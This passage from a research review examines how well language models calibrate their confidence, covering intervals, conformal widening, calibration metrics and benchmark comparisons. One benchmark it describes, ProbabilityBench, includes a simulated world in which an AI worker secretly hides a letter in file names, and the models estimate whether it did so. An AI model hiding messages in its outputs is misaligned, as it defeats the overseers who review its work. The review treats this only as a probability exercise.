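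The prompt's wording may also have contributed to the low coverage. The example prompt asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval", a phrase that survey reports use for sampling error. With thousands of respondents, that error might be only a point or two. A model that took the question this way would give a narrow interval even if it was very unsure of the percentage. The study didn't test how much this mattered.

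More reasoning gave no consistent benefit. The researchers ran nine of the models at low, medium and high effort where possible. Effort significantly changed the quality of the estimates for four of them, but in different directions. GPT-5.2 improved, with its median error falling from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium. DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared to get worse, but at low effort it ran out of tokens before giving an answer on 89% of the questions, and the ones it did answer were probably easier. Across all nine models, more effort led to wider intervals without a significant gain in coverage.

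This differs somewhat from the forecasting results, where higher reasoning effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage by 7 points and helped two other models a little, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Reasoning can combine scattered evidence about a future event, but it may help less with a survey result that the model either roughly remembers or doesn't.

### What an estimate is worth in data

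Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, asked six models for whole distributions instead of intervals. Each model chose a type of distribution and its parameters. The 178 quantities came from job listings, company finance records and the same US health survey. Many had random conditions attached, as in the average weight of adults with diabetes whose blood mercury falls within a certain range. The prompt explained that the spread should reflect uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individuals, which made the models less likely to confuse the two.

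The researchers tested how useful a model's estimate was by comparing it with an estimate from a few randomly chosen records. For the diabetes question, the estimate from records is the average weight of, say, five patients who meet the conditions. The table shows how often the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than the estimate from records.

| Records in the sample | Jobs | Company finance | Health |
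|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

On this measure, o4-mini's knowledge is worth fewer than five records for jobs and between ten and twenty for health. For company finance, it does about as well as every sample size, perhaps because a few huge companies make the average of even 30 records unreliable. Overall, Renda and colleagues describe the models' estimates as worth about five records.

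The distributions were more useful when combined with data. Updating o4-mini's distribution with five records gave a better estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time in all three domains. The spread matters here because an overconfident starting distribution gives the records too little weight.

The models were overconfident about company finance and health but underconfident about jobs. Their estimates about jobs were also less accurate than estimates made from five records, which suggests that their stated uncertainty at least reflected this inaccuracy. Changing the temperature, the amount of reasoning or the way of asking made little difference.

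The tests above all ask a model to estimate from memory or from news articles. *CausalDS* (2026) instead gave models data to analyse and asked them for the size of a causal effect with a 95% interval. Coverage was below 95% for every model on both of its exams, and well below for most. However, each run produced only 7 valid intervals on one exam and 34 on the other. Models were overconfident even when they had correctly decided that the data could identify the effect.

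### Widening intervals with past errors

Conformal prediction is a simple statistical method for correcting intervals that are too narrow. It measures how far a model's earlier intervals missed and widens new ones accordingly.

Suppose a developer wants 80% intervals and has nine earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known. For each one, the developer records how far the true value fell outside the interval, using a negative number if it fell inside. In order, the nine results are

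$$-4,\ -3,\ -2,\ -1,\ 1,\ 2,\ 4,\ 6,\ 15$$

Only four of the nine intervals contained the true value. The rule multiplies the target by one more than the number of past forecasts and rounds up if necessary, which here gives 0.8 × 10 = 8. The eighth result is 6, so the developer extends every new interval by 6 units at each end. A forecast of 117.8 to 118.2 for the silver deficit becomes 111.8 to 124.2.

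If the new question is the same kind as the old ones, its result is equally likely to rank in any of the ten places among them. It ranks in the lowest eight 80% of the time, and in those cases the widened interval contains the true value. The argument doesn't depend on how the model produced its intervals or on how bad they were.

The correction, which Epstein and colleagues calculated from another 500 puzzles, brought coverage close to the requested level for all three main models. The average Winkler score fell by 25% for 90% intervals, 28% for 95% intervals and 59% for 99% intervals, so the gain in coverage outweighed the added width.

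*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* widened each interval in proportion to its original width, which suits a mix of questions about percentages and salaries. Coverage rose to near 95% for most groups of questions. The paper says that the intervals had to become 2 to 5 times as wide, but its formula sets each new bound at 2 to 5 times the original width from the estimate, so the full interval becomes 4 to 10 times as wide. With a factor of 2, an interval from 10% to 14% around an estimate of 12% would become 4% to 20%.

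High confidence levels also require more past data than the paper recommends. Its minimum is 15 past answers for each model and type of question, but at the 95% level the rule produces a finite interval only with at least 19. With 30, roughly the number available for each group in the study, the rule uses the largest past error, so one very bad estimate can determine the width of every new interval.

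The correction guarantees coverage only on average. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, the widened intervals might contain the true value for all of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and coverage would still be 80%. The guarantee no longer holds if the new questions differ from the old ones, as they might when a model starts forecasting in a new field.

Conformal correction uses recorded outcomes to adjust the widths of the intervals, so restoring average coverage doesn't show that the model already had calibrated uncertainty despite being trained for accuracy. A better test, which neither study ran, would compare corrected intervals that keep the model's own differences in width with intervals of one fixed width around the same estimates. If the model's widths were informative, its corrected intervals should have better Winkler scores.

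### Accurate rates and hesitant forecasts

Two reports seem to contradict the finding of overconfidence. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, asked models to predict how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's success rate, gave the models the other agents' results along with descriptions, and averaged the predictions of five simulated experts with different backgrounds. The predictions from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were typically off by about 5 percentage points, and their ECE was very good, between 1.6 and 4.1 points.

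An accurate estimate of a success rate is also a calibrated probability. If a model predicts that an agent will succeed at 60% of tasks and the agent succeeds at 58%, then 60% is a nearly correct probability of success on a task picked at random. The low ECE therefore follows from the accurate estimates and doesn't show that the model could estimate the likely size of its errors. To test that, Lorenz and Fritz also asked for a plausible range around each estimate. These ranges contained the true rate between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Because the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, they caution against reading the ranges as calibrated intervals.

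The accuracy depended on the supplied evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, leaving only numbers, the correlation between predicted and true rates turned negative on two of the three benchmarks.

The other report comes from the forecasting company FutureSearch. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes an audit of 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. One question asked whether turnout in New York's 2025 mayoral election would exceed 1.3 million. The agent noted that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that general elections usually drew 1.22 times as many, which gives 1.34 million. It then dismissed this ratio as unstable and put the chance at 25%. More than 2 million people voted. In another case, the agent worked out how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution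 but put the chance of adoption at 8%. The Council adopted one by that route.

These forecasts look underconfident compared with the agent's own reasoning, but an 8% chance that something will happen is also a 92% chance that it won't, which is a confident forecast. The examples came from the agent's worst results, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes give 8% to an event that happens. In one of Schwarz's four cases, the agent was overconfident. It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8% by the end of the year, and the peso fell by about 5%. Still, the cases show that a model can reason well and attach a poor probability to its conclusion. Schwarz suggests that RLHF may have pushed models away from strong conclusions, the opposite of the effect usually blamed on post-training, but he calls the examples rare.

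### Possible causes of narrow intervals

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation for their results without mentioning training. They suggest that a model has a reasonable distribution for the answer but uses only a random section of it each time it responds. On this account, the model gives the interval that would be right if that section were the whole distribution, so the interval leaves out the tails.

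If the stretch contains 65% of the distribution, a 90% interval within it contains 0.9 × 65%, or 59%, of the whole, and a 99% interval contains 64%. Requesting more certainty therefore barely raises coverage, which matches the flat coverage on the puzzles. The theory also predicts that the interval will shift when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Epstein and colleagues prove that if the theory is right, a developer can recover the correct 90% interval for a question by collecting many of the model's 90% intervals and taking the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. But they present the theory as an assumption and don't report trying this method.

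Results from Bahaj and colleagues allow a rough check. They combined three of GPT-4o-mini's 95% intervals for each question by taking the lowest and highest bounds. If each stretch contains a share $\beta$ of a calibrated distribution, the theory predicts that the combined interval will contain the true value with an average probability of

$$\frac{1-\beta}{2} + 0.95\,\beta$$

| | One interval | Three combined, predicted | Three combined, observed |
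|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 21% | 60% | 36% |
| Medicine | 60% | 79% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 67% | 82% | 76% |

The intervals moved, and together they covered more than any single interval, but less than predicted in all three subjects. Either the intervals don't move as freely as the theory assumes, or the model's full distribution is already too narrow or in the wrong place. Neglected tails may partly explain the shortfall on these questions, but they can't fully explain it.

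People also give intervals that are too narrow. Psychologists call this overprecision, and Bahaj and colleagues report that it is the most consistently observed form of human overconfidence. People show it without being trained by correctness-only reinforcement learning, so models may have picked up narrow ranges from human writing, just as a model could reproduce analysts' published estimates without their private doubts.

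None of the interval tests above included human participants, so it's unclear whether models state worse intervals than people do. The only comparisons with people are of stated confidence in an answer. In an online experiment, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found people far less overconfident than models of similar accuracy. When completely sure of an answer, people were about as overconfident as GPT-4o, but their bias shrank as they became less certain, while the models' bias grew. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that three models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of a task less than people typically do. A review, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), is more favourable to the models. It cites work in which people and models were both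 overconfident, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well.

Narrow intervals would be expected if the stronger versions of the claim were true, but the companies don't disclose how they trained these models, so the tests can't identify the cause. Two results don't fit well with accuracy training being the only cause. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, which answer without extended reasoning, were about as overconfident as the reasoning models. Newer generations also had better coverage in the forecasting test, although steadily heavier training for accuracy should have made coverage worse if nothing else had changed. But much else may have changed, including training aimed at calibration.

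Open models would allow a cleaner test. Epstein and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was also overconfident on the puzzles. Its developer publishes the pretrained version too, so researchers could give that version the same puzzles after showing it a few examples. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their interval score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Training one copy of an open model with that reward and another with a reward for the median alone would directly test whether the choice of reward affects the calibration of stated intervals, as the experiments with sets of answers did for sample spread.

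## Whether accuracy and calibration are separate abilities

The claim that training for accuracy stops models learning calibrated uncertainty can be true only if a model can get better at answering questions without getting better at judging how likely its answers are to be correct. If the two abilities always improved together, developers could improve calibration by training for accuracy alone.

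Scoring accuracy and calibration separately doesn't prove that they are separate abilities. The case is stronger if some models do well on one and badly on the other, if training can improve one without the other, and if the pattern persists when researchers measure confidence in another way. Psychologists look for similar evidence when deciding whether two tests measure different constructs, which are qualities that can't be observed directly.

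### Valid answers with the wrong probabilities

Games of chance come close to testing formula accuracy, because theory gives the exact probabilities. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) made ten requests to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, such as to flip a coin, roll a die or pick a card. They made each request five times, then repeated the test with wording such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added.

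GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat gave only valid answers to the coin, die and card prompts, but their token probabilities were far from the theoretical ones. Both models answered "heads" every time, with a probability of almost 1. GPT-4.1 gave the number 4 a probability of 0.92 even when the prompt described the die as fair. With the more explicit card prompt, DeepSeek-Chat gave its usual choice, the seven of hearts, a probability of 0.99.

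A valid answer is weaker evidence that a model knows the odds than a correct formula is, since a model can name a face of a die without knowing that each one has a probability of one sixth. Both models did state the right distributions in conversation, which is closer to formula accuracy, but Toney-Wails and Wails present those conversations only as examples. The models apparently knew the odds but failed to match them when sampling, and that failure is weak evidence about how well they judge their own answers.

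*Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (Kensho, 2025) tests models on problems where one answer is more likely than the other. In one, someone draws a marble from a bag containing 98 blue and 99 red ones, and the model completes the sentence with a colour. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure is 50.3%. Across 10,000 new problems, GPT-5.2 always chose the more common colour, which would earn full marks for accuracy, but its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1.

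A model should also behave this way if it treats the sentence as a request for its best guess, as Wagner and Abend argue about coin tosses. The marble problems therefore show that a model can give the best answer while its token probabilities don't match the odds, but it could still know the odds and state them correctly if asked. Kensho could also read GPT-5.2's token probabilities only with reasoning switched off, so the result may not apply to the model as most people use it.

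### Describing likelihood and spread in words

A prompt can supply a distribution, so that a test of whether models can describe its spread doesn't depend on what they know. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates for events such as a catastrophic flood. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for the event's likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty of the prediction, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

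The researchers varied where the estimates were centred and how tightly they clustered. They scored how well the order of a model's phrases matched the order of the underlying numbers, with a deduction for phrases it never used. A perfect score is 1, and a model choosing phrases at random would put about half the pairs in the right order before the deduction.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty, where no model exceeded 0.40. Its scores didn't change when the prompt stated the centre and concentration of the estimates directly, so its low uncertainty score wasn't caused by difficulty calculating them from the list.

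The uncertainty score is harsher than it would be if it ranked the lists by their spread, because it ranks them by a concentration setting instead. At the same setting, estimates centred near 0 or 100% are closer together than estimates centred near 50%. For example, estimates centred on 5% at the loosest setting have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, while those centred on 55% at the next setting have one of 4.0. The first list is ranked as more uncertain even though its numbers are closer together. When the researchers ranked the lists by variance, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 and four models passed 0.40.

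The deduction for unused phrases is also questionable, because even the widest lists had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, and a sensible reader might never call any of them "completely uncertain". Still, GPT-5.4 described the centre much better than the spread under both ways of ranking the lists. It was also the best model at both tasks, however large the deduction was.

### Tasks with exactly known probabilities

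On most real questions, nobody can check whether 76% was the right confidence for a particular case, because it has only one outcome. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating three worlds and calculating the exact probabilities. Models read short memos and estimate the chance that a journal will accept a paper, that a company will default on its debts, or that an AI worker has hidden a secret letter in a file name.

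In the file-name world, the worker hides the letter half the time, always at a position that depends on the type of report. The other letters in the name are random. Suppose the memo narrows the secret letter down to eight possibilities, and one of those eight appears at the right position. If the worker hid the secret, the chance of seeing that particular letter is 1/8. If not, it is 1/26. The probability that the worker hid it is therefore

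$$\frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 0.76$$

If one model gives a 76% probability that the worker hid the letter and another gives 95%, they have the same accuracy because both favor the same answer. Dai and colleagues distinguish them by KL divergence, which here is the expected extra log loss from using a model's probability instead of the exact one. It is 0 for the first model and 0.20 for the second.

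The study tested 16 models, half of which return a probability directly instead of writing text. Each model received 25 memos with known outcomes as examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave the best probabilities for peer review, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the best in the other two worlds. The main comparison is between probability error and price, so it doesn't show whether the most accurate models also gave the best probabilities.

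Adding examples didn't reliably reduce error. GPT-5.6 Luna's peer-review error rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. Ignoring the memos and always predicting the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would give an error of about 0.36. With the same examples, the error of Jev, one of the models that return probabilities directly, fell from 0.248 to 0.203. Luna may have overgeneralized from a few accepted and rejected papers, though its results varied widely between worlds and between sets of examples.

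Another of their experiments gives the clearest case of formula accuracy without good probabilities. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna studied 50 memos and wrote a program to judge new ones. The agent was told to maximise accuracy, although the program had to return a probability. In the easiest version of the file-name world, where the memo gives the exact secret letter, one program found the right rule and made the best possible judgement on all 500 test memos. It was right on 97.8% of them, because in the other 11 the secret letter appeared at the right position by accident.

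The program returned a probability of 1 whenever the letters matched, including in all 11 of the cases it got wrong. The correct value is 26/27, or about 96%. This is only one program, and the agent might well have worked out the 96% if its instructions had rewarded accurate probabilities. The result illustrates what an accuracy objective leaves out, but it is weak evidence that the model lacked the ability to work out accurate probabilities.

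### Different leaders for accuracy and confidence

In Tao and colleagues' comparison of 80 models, larger models generally had better calibration and discrimination, so accuracy and reliable confidence tended to improve together. Exceptions on MMLU-Pro are some evidence that accuracy and calibration are separate abilities. GPT-4.1 was among the more accurate models but was poorly calibrated, while the open model Qwen3-235B was less accurate but gave more reliable confidence.

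The results depended somewhat on the measure of confidence. Hedging words, which a second model converted into numbers, gave better calibration and better discrimination between right and wrong answers than token probabilities or stated percentages. But with hedging words, some of the smallest models appeared unusually good at discrimination. Tao and colleagues traced this to replies that didn't follow the instructions. The second model scored those replies as uncertain, and many of them were wrong, which raised the small models' discrimination scores.

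Their results also differ from most comparisons of pretrained and post-trained models. Post-training improved both calibration and discrimination on all three measures across the Qwen3 sizes they tested. One possible reason is that their prompt asked for brief reasoning before the answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues had found that pretrained models are often badly calibrated when they reason first.

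ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were on maths or spatial reasoning, and others asked for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate at 82.7%, and the paper calls Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated. But both models had a Brier score of 0.103, so the reported scores don't support that distinction.

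The Brier score isn't a pure measure of calibration either, since it also depends on discrimination and accuracy. Five models scored worse than the paper's baseline of 0.1875, which comes from guessing at random with 25% confidence. But the invented model in the first section, which gave every answer 60% confidence, also scored worse than the baseline, at 0.24, even though it was perfectly calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does show miscalibration, because the worst score a calibrated model can get is 0.25, when it always says 50% and is right half the time.

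A human volunteer provides better evidence that accuracy and calibration are separate abilities. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer got 70.5% right, 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but had almost the same Brier score, 0.105. If each had given every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's actual score was about 50% better than this constant forecast, while Gemini's was 28% better. One person can't represent people in general, but this volunteer's confidence was clearly more informative than Gemini's despite the lower accuracy.

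The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a more practical test, RadLE 2.0, a set of 200 radiology cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Sixteen models gave a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4, or said "I don't know" for no points. High-confidence answers earned full points if right and lost the same number if wrong.

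Google's Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed the most cases correctly, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score when the scoring took confidence into account. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising when to pass a case to a radiologist. The best model scored 758 out of a possible 2,000, compared with 989 for a panel of radiologists. According to the CRASH Lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often.

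This scoring is only a partial test of calibration. If gains and losses match at every confidence level, a model scores best by claiming maximum confidence whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, even if its chance of being right is only 60%. The score therefore mainly tests whether a model can tell when to answer. A single confidence threshold in the proposal by Kalai and colleagues has the same limitation. The results still show that the most accurate model lost the lead because of its errors.

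### How accuracy changes a calibration score

Comparisons like these have a statistical problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, point out that a model can get a better ECE simply by answering more questions correctly. If a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and its accuracy is $a$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |a-q|, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2$$

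Suppose a small model gets 60% of the questions right, a large one gets 80% right, and both always say they are 95% sure. The small model's ECE is 0.35 and the large model's is 0.15. The large model looks much better calibrated, yet neither model's confidence helps identify which answers are wrong. Something similar happened when Damani and colleagues trained a model only for correctness. Its ECE fell as its accuracy rose, even though its confidence became more extreme.

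If the small model were more cautious and always reported 85% confidence, the large model would still have the better scores. To compare the two at the same accuracy, Yang and colleagues would weight each of the large model's right answers by 0.75 and each wrong answer by 2, so that right answers make up 60% of the total weight.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
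| Small | 60% | 85% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Large | 80% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Large, reweighted | 60% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The ranking reverses on both measures. Yang and colleagues looked for such reversals between small and large models from the same family, and between versions of a model with more and less reasoning. They used five question sets and three measures of confidence. Besides reweighting, they compared two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, and had both models rate the same pool of answers.

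Across 40 comparisons, larger differences in accuracy went with larger differences in ECE, with a correlation of −0.67. At least one of the three methods reversed the ECE ranking in 72% of 120 cases, but each ranking had three chances to be reversed. Reweighting and the comparison on shared outcomes both reversed it in 30% of cases, which is still often enough to make a raw ranking unreliable. Reversals were much less common when the models' accuracies differed by less than 10 points. They were least common on MMLU-Pro, which Tao and colleagues used.

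Reweighting can also mislead. Suppose the large model gets 80% right and always assigns 80% confidence, while the small one gets 60% right and always assigns 70%. The large model is perfectly calibrated, and the small one has an ECE of 0.10. After reweighting to 60% accuracy, the large model has an ECE of 0.20 and ranks below the small one. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's 80% confidence needs the original score, because it measures calibration on the questions the model was actually given. The reversals show that accuracy affects calibration rankings, but they don't show that the probabilities from the model that originally ranked higher were less reliable.

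### Difficulty and overconfidence

Accuracy also depends on the questions. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. A model that always gives 70% confidence would show an extreme form of this effect, because it would be overconfident on questions it gets right 50% of the time and underconfident on those it gets right 90% of the time. If two models answer the same questions, they are harder for the weaker one, so it may look more overconfident even if both models adjust their confidence to difficulty in the same way.

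The hard–easy effect is difficult to isolate because hard questions usually differ from easy ones in subject as well as difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced LifeEval, a set of questions that all share one subject. A model receives a person's age and sex and predicts how long that person will live, within a range of a given size. US life tables supply the actual probability that the range is right. The model's confidence should rise and fall with this probability. For example, if it receives only someone's sex and has to be right to within a year, it has enough information to report low confidence. Any hard–easy effect would appear as confidence that changes too little as the probability changes.

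Results in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) fit that pattern. The paper compares 12 models' estimates of their success with their actual success. When the estimates came from the models' ratings of effort, estimated success minus actual success was higher on hard tasks than on standard ones for all 12. The difference rose from 0.02 to 0.26 for the GPT model, and from −0.17 to −0.06 for the Claude model, which underestimated its success on both kinds of task.

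The paper also reports that, on the standard tasks, all 12 models expected less success when they rated their ability than when they rated their confidence. The GPT model's overestimate fell from 0.11 to almost zero. The same three models were the most overconfident on both ratings, but ratings of effort produced a noticeably different order. So the amount of overconfidence depends heavily on what the researcher asks, while the ranking of models is more stable, at least between similar questions.

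### What remains when accuracy is equal

Discrimination, as measured by AUROC, is less vulnerable to this problem than ECE. AUROC compares a model's confidence in its right answers with its confidence in its wrong ones, so a higher share of right answers doesn't by itself raise it. In the invented example, it stays at 0.5 for both models because neither model's confidence was informative. AUROC can still vary with the test, since errors on harder questions may be more difficult to recognise.

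Training experiments can control for accuracy more directly, because they can produce two models with nearly the same accuracy. Damani and colleagues' two copies were about equally accurate on HotpotQA, so accuracy can't explain why only the copy rewarded for honest confidence stated confidence that was well calibrated and informative.

This is evidence that giving right answers and stating how likely they are to be right are separate abilities. It doesn't show that the model trained only for correctness lacked information about which answers were likely to be right, since its token probabilities still ranked them fairly well. The evidence that the two abilities are entirely independent is weaker still, since larger models tend to improve at both, and recognising a wrong answer often takes some of the same knowledge as finding the right one.

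For numerical estimates, the same control would require models whose central estimates are equally accurate, because an interval can miss the true value either when its centre is wrong or when it is too narrow. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' test doesn't provide this control, since it covered descriptions of a supplied spread rather than models' own estimates. If two models' estimates were typically off by the same amount but only one gave calibrated intervals, accuracy couldn't explain the difference.
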